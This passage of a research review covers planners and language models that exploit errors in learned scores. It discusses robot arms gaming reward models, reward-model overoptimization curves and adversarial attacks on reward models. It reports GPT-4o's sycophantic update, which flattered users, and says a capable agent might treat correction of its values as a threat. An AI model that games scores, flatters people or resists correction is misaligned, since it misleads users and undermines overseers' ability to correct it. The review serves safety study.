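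With a learned scorer, hard search did worse than gentle search in every column, and worse than the cloned policy with no planner. With the perfect scorer, hard search beat the cloned policy everywhere except on the hopper. The hopper tended to fall over because the search covers only 20 steps, so the learned scorer doesn't account for all of the loss there.

The drawer with human labels is the starkest case. Gentle search opened it in all 20 runs and hard search opened it in none of 20, even though the planner started from a cloned policy that opened it in all 10 of its runs.

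The effect persisted when the planner used a learned world model instead of the exact simulator. Harder search against the learned scorer still lowered the return on the drawer task from 842 to 650, while search against the perfect scorer reached 1,013. The effect also persisted with a scorer that worked from camera images, where hard search opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. Bakshi and Bose also tried a much simpler method, which samples several noisy versions of the next action and takes the one with the highest score. With 500 labels and 16 versions to choose from, this method did worse than taking a single version at random.

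Search against an imperfect scorer sometimes helped. On a task where the arm opens a window, hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, hard search achieved a return of 948 on the drawer task, better than the cloned policy, but its return on the plate task fell further, to 319.

### Why the usual checks gave no warning

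Developers normally test a scorer on pairs of clips held out of its training. The drawer scorer with human labels got 97% of these pairs right, the most of any scorer in the study, but it was the worst one to plan against. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels got 88% right, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return on the planner's own candidates. Testing can also underrate a scorer. The hopper scorer's correlation with true reward was only 0.08 on the labelled data, but it ranked the planner's candidates fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66.

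The human labels seem to fall short on the pairs that people found too close to call. The labeller marked 55 of the 300 drawer pairs as ties. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did just as well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they dropped the 55 ties instead, it never opened the drawer, even though the remaining pairs were correctly ordered. The planner's candidates are all small variations on one plan, so ranking them requires fine distinctions that people can't easily make.

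Bakshi and Bose saw hard search fail in two ways. In one, with synthetic labels, the arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace that the training data never covered, and stayed there. The scorer's rating of the whole episode rose sharply while the true return fell, as the argument about planners predicts.

With human labels, the hand pulled at the air about 10 centimeters short of the handle, and the scorer's rating of the episode fell too. Bakshi and Bose suggest, but do not claim to have proven, that the planner kept choosing plans that looked good when it made them but no longer did when it planned again at the next step. If they are right, the failure to open the drawer isn't a clean example of a planner exploiting a wrong score, because the robot also did badly by that score.

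A policy's success rate can also rise while it learns to exploit errors in the score. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against Robometer, a general-purpose scorer that judges camera images of a robot against an instruction. The policy did not search when acting. The robot had to open the middle drawer while the one above it stood partly open. Training raised successes by 10 percentage points, but it also raised the share of runs in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead by 11 points. When the reward was based on actual completion of the task, successes rose by 14 points and wrong drawers by less than 2. When the policies were run on a physical robot arm, the one trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of runs, up from 8% before training.

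Robometer separates successes from failures well overall, because most failures make no progress and score low. But its scores barely distinguish opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one, and both score far higher than making no progress. Training therefore turned some of the attempts that made no progress into successes and others into openings of the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues applied this reasoning to a second task, in which the robot stacks a cube next to a decoy. They predicted in advance which one of three arrangements would lead training to favor the decoy. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, and wrong stacks disappeared in the other two.

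### Planners that are wrong about what will happen

Tian and colleagues studied the opposite defect, in planners whose world models mispredicted the results of their plans. Success on their two-room task fell from 56% to 39% between rounds 11 and 30 of the search, and the effect was large in seven of the 13 combinations they tested.

They also measured how the search comes to select errors by carrying out 50 of the planner's candidates from a single round and comparing the real differences between them with the predicted ones. At round 10, the real difference between two candidates was 85% of the predicted difference. At round 20 it was only 44%, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on prediction error.

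The failure in the two-room task came from an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for every unit of action, but the accompanying position records showed it moving only one. The world model therefore underestimated how far an action would carry the agent, and the search found plans whose actions were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected records, success rose to 82%, and the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 5%. One faulty dataset therefore accounts for much of one of the most dramatic results. However, the model had passed its ordinary validation test, and planners also lost solved problems in tasks with other data.

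The predictions barely distinguished good plans from bad ones. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separating the two and 0.5 means guessing, the predicted closeness to the goal scored 0.51 in the two-room task. The best of several measures of how unfamiliar the predicted outcome looked scored 0.56. Because the planner had optimized these predictions, a failing plan still came with a realistic picture of reaching the goal.

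In *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), longer search mostly stopped helping but did little harm. The planner steered a simulated four-legged robot through a maze, adjusting each plan with up to 90 gradient steps. The first 10 steps reduced the real error, measured as distance from the goal in the model's internal representation, from 25.3 to 23.0. The real error was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted error kept falling.

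The same world model was better at choosing among plans that didn't come from the search. Liu and colleagues gave it sets of eight plans and checked how often it picked the one that turned out best. It did so 12% of the time when the plans came from the long search, no better than chance, and 27% of the time when they were action sequences from recorded experience. An error shared by all the given plans doesn't affect which one the model picks, but a search that can adjust the plans can move toward those the error favors most.

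Liu and colleagues therefore trained another network to propose plans based on recorded experience, and used the world model to choose among them. With this method, the robot reached its goal in 79% of episodes, compared with 68% for the long search. Adding five small gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the original proposal, raised the success rate to 89% and still used only about 1/26 as much computation as the long search.

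More search can also help a great deal even when the score is unreliable. When Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, increased the number of plans that a planner scored from 320 to 9,000, its success at pushing a T-shaped block into place rose from 12.5% to 67.4%. They compared only two amounts of search, so success may have peaked somewhere in between. Letting the planner look at the results and replan as it went also raised its success in a maze task from 77% to 91%. But by the end of the larger search, the score no longer helped in choosing among the remaining plans. In the maze, the top-scoring plan of the last round succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 77% for a random plan from the same round.

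### Which errors the planner would want to fix

A planner can choose badly because its world model predicts the wrong outcome or because it scores the outcome wrongly. An experimenter can tell these apart by scoring what each plan really does instead of what the world model predicts. Zhang and Li did this and rated the planner's choices on a scale where 0 means always picking the best available plan and 1 means doing no better than a random pick. In the maze, using real outcomes lowered the figure from 0.61 to 0.06, so the bad choices had come mainly from wrong predictions. In the block-pushing task, it lowered the figure only from 0.58 to 0.53, because the planner's measure of closeness to the goal was itself poor.

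*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a similar distinction formally. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the second is actually better. Some wrong reward function could always produce the same reversal, but a wrong world model can't reproduce the effect of every wrong reward function. For example, if the designers want the agent to press the left button and the agent wants to press the right one, no false belief about consequences would explain the disagreement. The paper also proves that nearly every imperfect world model is exploitable if the agent can vary its policy freely. The reversals may be tiny, but they can grow quickly as the agent looks further ahead.

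The failures in the two-room task, the reactor plan that broke the pressure limit, and the critics' inflated estimates were all errors by the planner's own standard. A more capable agent that noticed these errors in its predictions would want to correct them, as Turner expects.

By contrast, the arm that parks its hand in an unvisited corner predicted the outcome exactly and got the high score it was looking for, so if that score is what it values, it has nothing to fix. The robot trained with Robometer to open the wrong drawer is in much the same position, since its training made little distinction between the two drawers. The arm that pulls short of the handle would score higher if it searched less hard or planned further ahead. That gives it a reason to change how it plans, but only to raise its score, which might not get the drawer open.

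Only part of the evidence therefore bears directly on the argument about learned values. Much of the rest shows agents making mistakes they would want to avoid, though people still had to supply the fix in the experiments.

### Remedies and their limits

A common precaution is to train several networks and distrust plans on which they disagree. Bakshi and Bose tried this with five scorers, subtracting the size of the disagreement from the average score. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. With human labels, the drawer opened in 1 of 10 runs, and the return on the plate task didn't improve. Scorers that learn from the same labels share mistakes, and their disagreement understated the real spread of error by a factor of up to 2.8. Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five world models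 in the two-room task, and the success rate rose from 39% to 61%.

Another approach is to search less. Stopping at the best round would have given Tian and colleagues' planner 56% in the two-room task, but finding that round requires actually testing the plans. Tripling the candidates or doubling the rounds brought no significant gain.

Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates by true return, then used the rule from their theorem to set the strength of the search. The arm then succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. With the human-label scorer, the rule called for no search at all. The rule was the safest remedy they tested, but on the drawer and plate tasks the robot still did slightly worse than the cloned policy with no planner, so search was not worthwhile there. The rule produced a gain on the hopper, but on the window task, where search helps, it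 lost some of the benefit.

The rule's performance also depends on who ranks the pairs. When the author whose labels had trained the scorer ranked the 100 pairs, the rule overestimated the scorer's reliability, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, the planner barely searched and the drawer opened in every run. Correcting for the large number of ties raised the result with the original labeler's rankings to 10 of 10 as well.

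Labelling the planner's own behavior helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 synthetic labels, ran the planner against it, and used another 250 labels on what the planner then did. Hard search scored 834 on the drawer, against 504 when all 500 labels came from the original data. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised the score to 975, which is better than the cloned policy and as good as using 2,000 of the original labels. The new labels cover the places where the search goes, such as the corner where the arm had held its hand. However, they came from a program with access to the true reward, so the test doesn't show how well people would spot the same failures.

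Several remedies keep plans close to what the agent has experienced. Boney and colleagues trained a network to remove noise from recorded behavior, and penalized plans that the network altered a lot, since those are probably unfamiliar. The penalty raised their sampling planner's average return on the two-legged runner from 10,955 to 12,967. The gradient planner, which had failed completely without the penalty, reached 12,796. Liu and colleagues' proposals work on the same principle. Such remedies may also steer the agent away from very good plans that are unfamiliar.

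Tian and colleagues' check on whether a plan's actions fit its predicted results helped only some planners. It nearly doubled success in the two-room task, and with a different world model and planner it raised success there from 56% to 94%. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time. But it brought no significant gain for planners that seldom lost problems they had already solved, and in one block-pushing test success dropped from 67% to 52%. They recommend first measuring how often a planner loses solved problems, and adding the check only if it does so often.

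Knowing how a learned score is wrong can make it easy to fix. Luo and colleagues edited the images of each attempt before scoring them, returning every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting place, so a robot got no credit for opening the wrong drawer. During training, the success rate rose by 14 points and the rate of opening wrong drawers by only 2, about the same as with the true reward. This fix works because someone already knew that the robot was moving the wrong objects.

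### What small robots can show about capable agents

These experiments show that a planner with perfect predictions can do worse than no planner, and the perfect-scorer control shows that errors in the learned score are responsible. A scorer can pass the standard tests and still fail in this way. The effect is far from universal, since search helped with the window and six of Tian and colleagues' 13 planners lost few problems or none.

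The robot studies provide much less evidence about how common the failure would be in a capable agent. Bakshi and Bose's scorers were small networks, mostly trained on a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons. An agent that learned from vast amounts of human writing could have much better values, but it would also have far more options, and the studies don't show which difference would matter more.

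The bad outcomes were also modest, as expected with so few options. A hand stopped in a corner, or a robot opened the wrong drawer. Nothing resembled the tiny molecular smiley faces, but a robot arm can't make them, so their absence is weak evidence. The researchers could also measure every failure because each task had a known true reward, but nobody has such a measure for the values people would want a capable agent to have.

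The experiments also don't test Turner's main claim, that an agent would steer its own thinking away from plans that might fool it. None of these planners could consider whether a line of search was safe to pursue. Liu and colleagues' planner comes closest. It chooses among suggestions that come from experience, somewhat as Turner's pseudocode does. It beat the planner that optimized hard, which supports Turner's view that the source of the suggestions matters a lot. But its designers gave it the right goal as an image, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent makes sensible suggestions in pursuit of quartz.

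## How this compares with overoptimizing a reward model

Researchers have measured the effects of searching for high learned scores far more often in language models than in robots. Developers train a reward model on human judgements, then optimize a language model's answers for the reward model's score. Past some point the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call overoptimization. A planner that exploits flaws in its own values would do something similar. But a reward model is separate from the language model it helps to train, and developers can inspect it, correct it or throw it away.

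### An experiment with a stand-in for human judgement

Detecting a small decline in quality takes many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and used them to label which of two answers to a prompt was better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

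The experimenters optimized for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself over many steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a muddled answer about tornadoes with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which scored well on both. The gold score for a single question can fall and rise like this as the number of answers grows, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

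Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's behavior has moved from the starting model's. Each answer has a probability under the optimized model and a probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over the answers the optimized model produces. If the starting model answers "a sponge" one time in ten and the optimized model always does, the divergence for that question is log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

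Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The average gold score, counted from the starting model's, then follows

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors eat into it. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 answers, where the gain is 1. At d = 4, or about 24 million answers, the whole gain is gone. Halving b doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so its peak is even more sensitive to b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the gain there from 1.36 to 1.79.

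Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the starting point, because it gives an infinite slope there.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks were higher and came later. More labels also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same labels four times made no difference. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

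Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to extremal failures, because independent, light-tailed noise would not make the gold score fall. They also note that their experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want.

### Whether the curves still hold

The 2022 experiment used models from the GPT-3 series, which are now long out of date, but the same rise and fall appears in later work. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, found that the formula for reinforcement learning even fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences without building a reward model.

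The effect of data is now clearer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derived a formula in which the best achievable gain grows with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The formula fitted the growth in the peak gain well, accounting for 95% to 99% of the variation. It also implies that data buys safety slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%, and ten times as much data justifies adding only about 2.3 to the allowed divergence. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a similar method that reweights existing answers, but not reinforcement learning.

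Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied a newer kind of reward model, a language model that reads two stories and names the better one. Some of these judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold model was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, language models trained against the verdict-only judges reached higher gold ratings. One reasoning judge gave better results at an earlier stage of its training, when it agreed with the gold model 79% of the time, than at a later stage, when it agreed 82% of the time. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. With the robot arm, too, the scorer that did best in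 testing was the worst one to plan against.

Some of the newer results differ from those of 2022. With the reasoning judges, the largest language model peaked after about 130 training steps, the next largest after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of the 460-step run. In 2022, the language model's size hardly affected when the peak came, though Gao and colleagues measured this in KL divergence rather than training steps. Many of the runs with verdict-only judges had barely begun to decline when they ended. The weakest constraint to stay close to the starting model also gave the highest gold ratings, so those runs were probably still on the rising part of the curve.

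A high gold rating did not guarantee good stories. In one setting that Raychev and colleagues checked, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of the language model opened with the same line. A different judge compared stories from the two kinds of training and preferred those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, or about half.

### Penalties for moving away

Developers often add a KL penalty in training, which lowers the score in proportion to the divergence. In the 2022 experiment, this penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In theory, such a penalty could also fail if the errors in the score are heavy-tailed.

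Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce one such model, lists several teams that trained successfully without it. One team found that the penalty kept its model so close to the starting model that its scores on a mathematics contest stopped improving. But two other teams kept the penalty and also reported large gains. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the starting model with a recent copy of the model being trained. The model can then move any distance from its original behavior in stages.

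### How far developers can harden a reward model

The most direct way to fix a reward model is to find its errors first. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored above average and a second scored very low. This worked on three leading reward models, and human annotators agreed that the highly scored answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

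Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these bad answers to the training data, marked as worse than ordinary ones, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, their attack stopped working. Language models could train against the resulting reward model for two to three times as many steps before quality fell. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training and raised peak quality only slightly. The benefit barely showed on a standard test of reward models, where the new model scored 84.0% and the ordinary one 83.3%.

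This attack finds an error only if the second reward model doesn't share it. The same problem limits ensembles, which combine several reward models and may penalize answers on which they disagree. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between disagreement and gold score for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for answers from their attack. Disagreement therefore helps identify the bizarre answers but is little help with ordinary ones. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles work better if their members have differed since the earliest stage of training, but even then all the members share some failures. Training can also exploit an ensemble's average. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes language models quickly finding answers that only some members score too highly.

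Pessimistic selection lowers the score of any answer that the reward model is unlikely to judge accurately. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal response to typical answers. When the prediction is far off, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a penalty from its score. They tested this with a small language model on grade-school mathematics, harder mathematics and a varied set of reasoning problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

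| Selection by | Grade-school mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on grade-school mathematics, the only kind of problem the small network had trained on, and reduced it less on the other two sets. On those sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best, so the reward model added nothing useful there, even with the penalty.

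Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that a suitably pessimistic rule never gets worse as the number of candidates grows, whereas best-of-n does once that number passes a threshold. They also proved a limit that applies to every selection rule. Suppose that ε is the typical size of the reward model's error on the starting model's answers, and that C measures how much more likely the ideal answers are under ideal behavior than under the starting model. In the worst case, any rule falls short of the ideal by at least

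¼ × √C × ε.

With an error of 0.1 and a C of 100, the shortfall is 0.25 on a scale where a perfect answer might score 1. The limit is mild if the starting model already gives good answers fairly often, and gets worse as the ideal behavior becomes less like anything the starting model does.

Developers can also keep collecting human judgements and retraining the reward model. If the constants in the reinforcement-learning curve stay the same in each round, splitting the training into k equal rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score, so each further round adds less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining and found that overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, but that some ways of starting each new round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

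A reward model that people keep correcting only has to rank the current model's answers well enough for the next stretch of training, not withstand unlimited search. On this view, its weaknesses mostly mean that developers need more labels. Those labels have to be correct, and developers may not be able to afford enough of them, particularly if each new exploit needs its own correction.

### The GPT-4o update

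In April 2025, the misleading labels came from OpenAI's users. On April 24 and 25, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its community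 forum, had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

The updated model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

This differs from the overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured, because they held the scorer fixed and optimized harder, while OpenAI changed what it was scoring. OpenAI also published no curve of score against quality. Its explanation points to a gap between what people approve of and what is good for them, which the gold-model experiment leaves out. People did approve of answers that were bad for them, so even a perfect model of their ratings would have rewarded some flattery.

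### A vulnerable system and a vulnerable helper

Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, make a distinction that helps apply these results to planners. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), they call the AI that acts in the world the main system, and any AI that helps train or check it a helper. A reward model is a helper. They worry most about vulnerable helpers, because an exploited helper affects what the main system learns to do. A main system with good aims but exploitable weaknesses isn't necessarily dangerous, especially if it can improve itself.

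The Go program KataGo is a vulnerable main system. It plays at a superhuman level by combining tree search with a learned evaluation of positions. Gleave's team trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attack still worked when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. KataGo plans with a faulty value function but does not benefit from the fault. Its goal is to win and the fault makes it lose, so the evaluation is wrong by KataGo's own standard. It also took an opponent to lead KataGo into the positions where the evaluation fails.

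An error in a helper can instead become part of the agent's own values. Suppose the diamond agent learns from a reward model that can't distinguish clear quartz from diamond. Training may then give the agent a value function that rates the two equally.

According to Gleave and colleagues, the risk that the main system will exploit the helper depends on its incentive and its ability to do so. The incentive is high in training against a reward model, because that training reinforces high scores. It is low in imitation learning, where the system only has to match examples. Ability depends partly on how much information the main system can get about the helper. It may have only a rough idea of how the helper works, be able to submit inputs and see the scores, or have full access to the helper's code and internal numbers.

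### Reward models and an agent's own values

An agent that plans with a learned value function both searches for plans and scores them. The table compares this kind of planning with the two ways of optimizing against a reward model.

| | Reinforcement learning on a reward model | Best-of-n with a reward model | Planning with learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the scorer is | Outside the system | Outside the system | Inside the agent |
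| When the search happens | During training | At each answer | At each decision |
| What limits departure from starting behavior | Often a KL penalty, sometimes only the length of training | No answer becomes more than n times as likely | Nothing, unless candidate plans come from learned habits |
| How people correct errors | Relabel answers and retrain the scorer | Relabel answers and retrain the scorer | Change what the agent values |
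| What the search can use | Scores of the system's own answers | Scores of n independent answers | Scores of as many imagined plans as the agent can afford, and sometimes the scorer's internal workings |

Developers can delete a reward model once training ends. The language model keeps the habits it learned, such as flattery, but it need not aim for high scores. In a situation where the old reward model would have scored an even stranger answer more highly, the language model has no particular tendency to find that answer. A planner keeps its scorer and uses it in every new situation, so it can find exploits that never occurred in training. Best-of-n is closer to a planner in this respect than reinforcement learning is, because it runs a new search for each question. Later research studies language models that score their own answers, which makes them more like planners too.

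The timing also affects whether developers can stop the search. During training, they can save a copy of the model every few steps, test the copies and release the best one. A planner may search for a few seconds and then act, and nobody tests its intermediate plans. The right amount of search for one decision may also be too much for the next.

A planner can have something like a KL penalty. MuZero uses a learned policy to select which moves to consider, and Turner expects an agent's experience to keep the plans it comes up with sensible. The protection this gives depends on the task. An agent can stay close to its habits and lose little if good plans resemble what it already does. But if its designers want it to solve problems that nobody has solved, the best plans will be far from those habits, where the worst-case shortfall that Huang and colleagues proved is largest.

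People can read a language model's bad answer, mark it as bad and retrain the reward model, usually before the answer has done any harm. With a planner, they may see the mistake only after the agent has acted, unless they review its plans first. If the agent has already learned the wrong values from the reward model, correcting the reward model isn't enough. Training also has to change the agent's own value function, and a capable agent, unlike a reward model, might treat that as a threat to what it values.

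The difference in the last row of the table can make the problem better or worse. Errors are easier to find because a planner can score far more plans than a person could label, and some planners follow the scorer's gradients directly to higher scores. But an agent that understands its own value function might notice where its judgement is unreliable and avoid those plans. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and they warn that their curves might not hold for models that are.

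### What carries over to a planner

As with reward models, the robot experiments found that searching harder against a learned score can first help and then hurt, and that a scorer's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor predictor of its reliability under search. Those planners had little in common with language models, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on text or on reinforcement learning. The reward-model studies add evidence that larger scorers and more data delay the decline, at least as measured by a gold model. An agent with values learned from a vast amount of material may therefore tolerate much more search than the small scorers in the robot studies did. But errors shared by every available scorer may remain, and Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests that extra data helps less and less.

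The numbers don't carry over to a planner, because the constants a and b describe particular reward models and KL divergence doesn't measure search equally well across methods. In the 2022 experiment, reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. A planner that builds each plan from scratch may have no starting distribution from which to measure KL divergence.

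The bizarre answers that Bukharin and colleagues found are also weaker evidence about planners than they seem. Their attack used a second reward model to steer toward answers that the first one misjudged. When they instead trained a language model for three times as long as was optimal, its answers fooled the same three reward models in only 18% to 24% of the cases that people judged, and many of its answers to other prompts were good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. A planner with slightly wrong values has no second scorer to show where those values err, so it resembles the longer training more than the attack. It might still reach the strange cases by searching much harder.

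Like the robot experiments, these studies don't test Turner's claim that an agent would avoid its own errors. Reinforcement learning reinforces answers that score well, and best-of-n selects the one that scores highest. Neither method has a way to predict that an answer will be misleading and exclude it before scoring.

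## Language models that optimize against their own judgement

Turner's claim is about agents that can think about their own thinking. Language models come closer to this than robot planners do, since they can reread a draft, criticize it and discuss whether their own rating deserves trust. But the argument about planners may not apply to language models, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and have no separate planning module like the diamond agent's. If no part of a model searches for high-scoring plans, the model would seem to have no process that looks for the errors in its values.

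### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of optimizing in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each situation from scratch, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns from many examples of good solutions and then produces new ones without searching. Training it takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over many later uses that each need little.

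With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the highest-scoring option, however strange, while an amortized optimizer only gets better at modelling its training examples. For example, someone might ask a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. Because the model learned from text that people have already written, extra computation would help it better imitate how people today would imagine such a book.

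An amortized system therefore tends to stay near its past behavior, and the main danger is that it generalizes badly. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin without doing any search. A direct optimizer can do something unlike anything it has done before. Millidge thinks Turner's account of values as many small influences essentially describes amortized agents, while Yudkowsky has in mind a direct optimizer of unlimited power.

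A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which leaves little room for a powerful search inside a single step. But each token it writes becomes input for the next, so a search can develop over many steps. Millidge saw written-out reasoning as a very basic form of direct optimization. For example, one reader's comment on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* says that GPT-4 made fewer errors in unusual code when it wrote a plan first.

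Developers have since added much more search. Current agents reason at length, abandon approaches that aren't working, make several attempts at a task and check the results. An amortized policy still generates the options, but choosing among them is direct optimization. Millidge expected such hybrids, and thought that people are hybrids too, acting on autopilot in familiar situations and planning when a new problem matters to them. So the argument about planners applies to a language model to the extent that it generates alternatives and keeps those it rates highest, though the amortized policy limits how strange those alternatives can be.

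### Ratings, votes and confidence

Experimenters measure a model's judgement of its own work by asking it for a rating, counting how often its answers agree, or calculating the probability it assigns to its own words. None of these is necessarily the value the model acts on. A model that gives an essay 9 out of 10 may only be following an instruction to grade it, just as a teacher can apply a rubric without caring about it.

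In most of these experiments, people wrote the program that picked the top-rated answer or rewarded the most common one. The model supplied the candidates and the scores, but it didn't decide to maximize the scores. This is the main limit on what the experiments can show about an agent's values. They are better evidence on the narrower question of whether a model judging its own work misses the kinds of errors it tends to make.

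### One model as author and judge

In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, criticizes it and rewrites it, often several times. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this on 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on a rubric covering grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested changes. Another copy of the same model rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Human raters with a background in the humanities then scored every version by the same rubric, three raters to an essay, without seeing the earlier versions.

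With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar was the only item on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the other three items, human scores levelled off after one round or eventually declined. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its essays were rising again by the later rounds.

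Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model, and so drift toward an essay that both overrate. One of their own controls complicates this explanation, because a copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the earlier conversation gave the essays scores that stayed close to the human ones. If the essays alone had inflated the judge's scores, they should have inflated this copy's scores too.

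Much of the inflation seems to come from the shared conversation instead. The gap between the judge's scores and the human raters' was clear when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. It was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. GPT-3.5 could therefore have caught the inflated scores by its own standard by reading the essay afresh, but the setup didn't give it that option.

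### Training a model on its own votes

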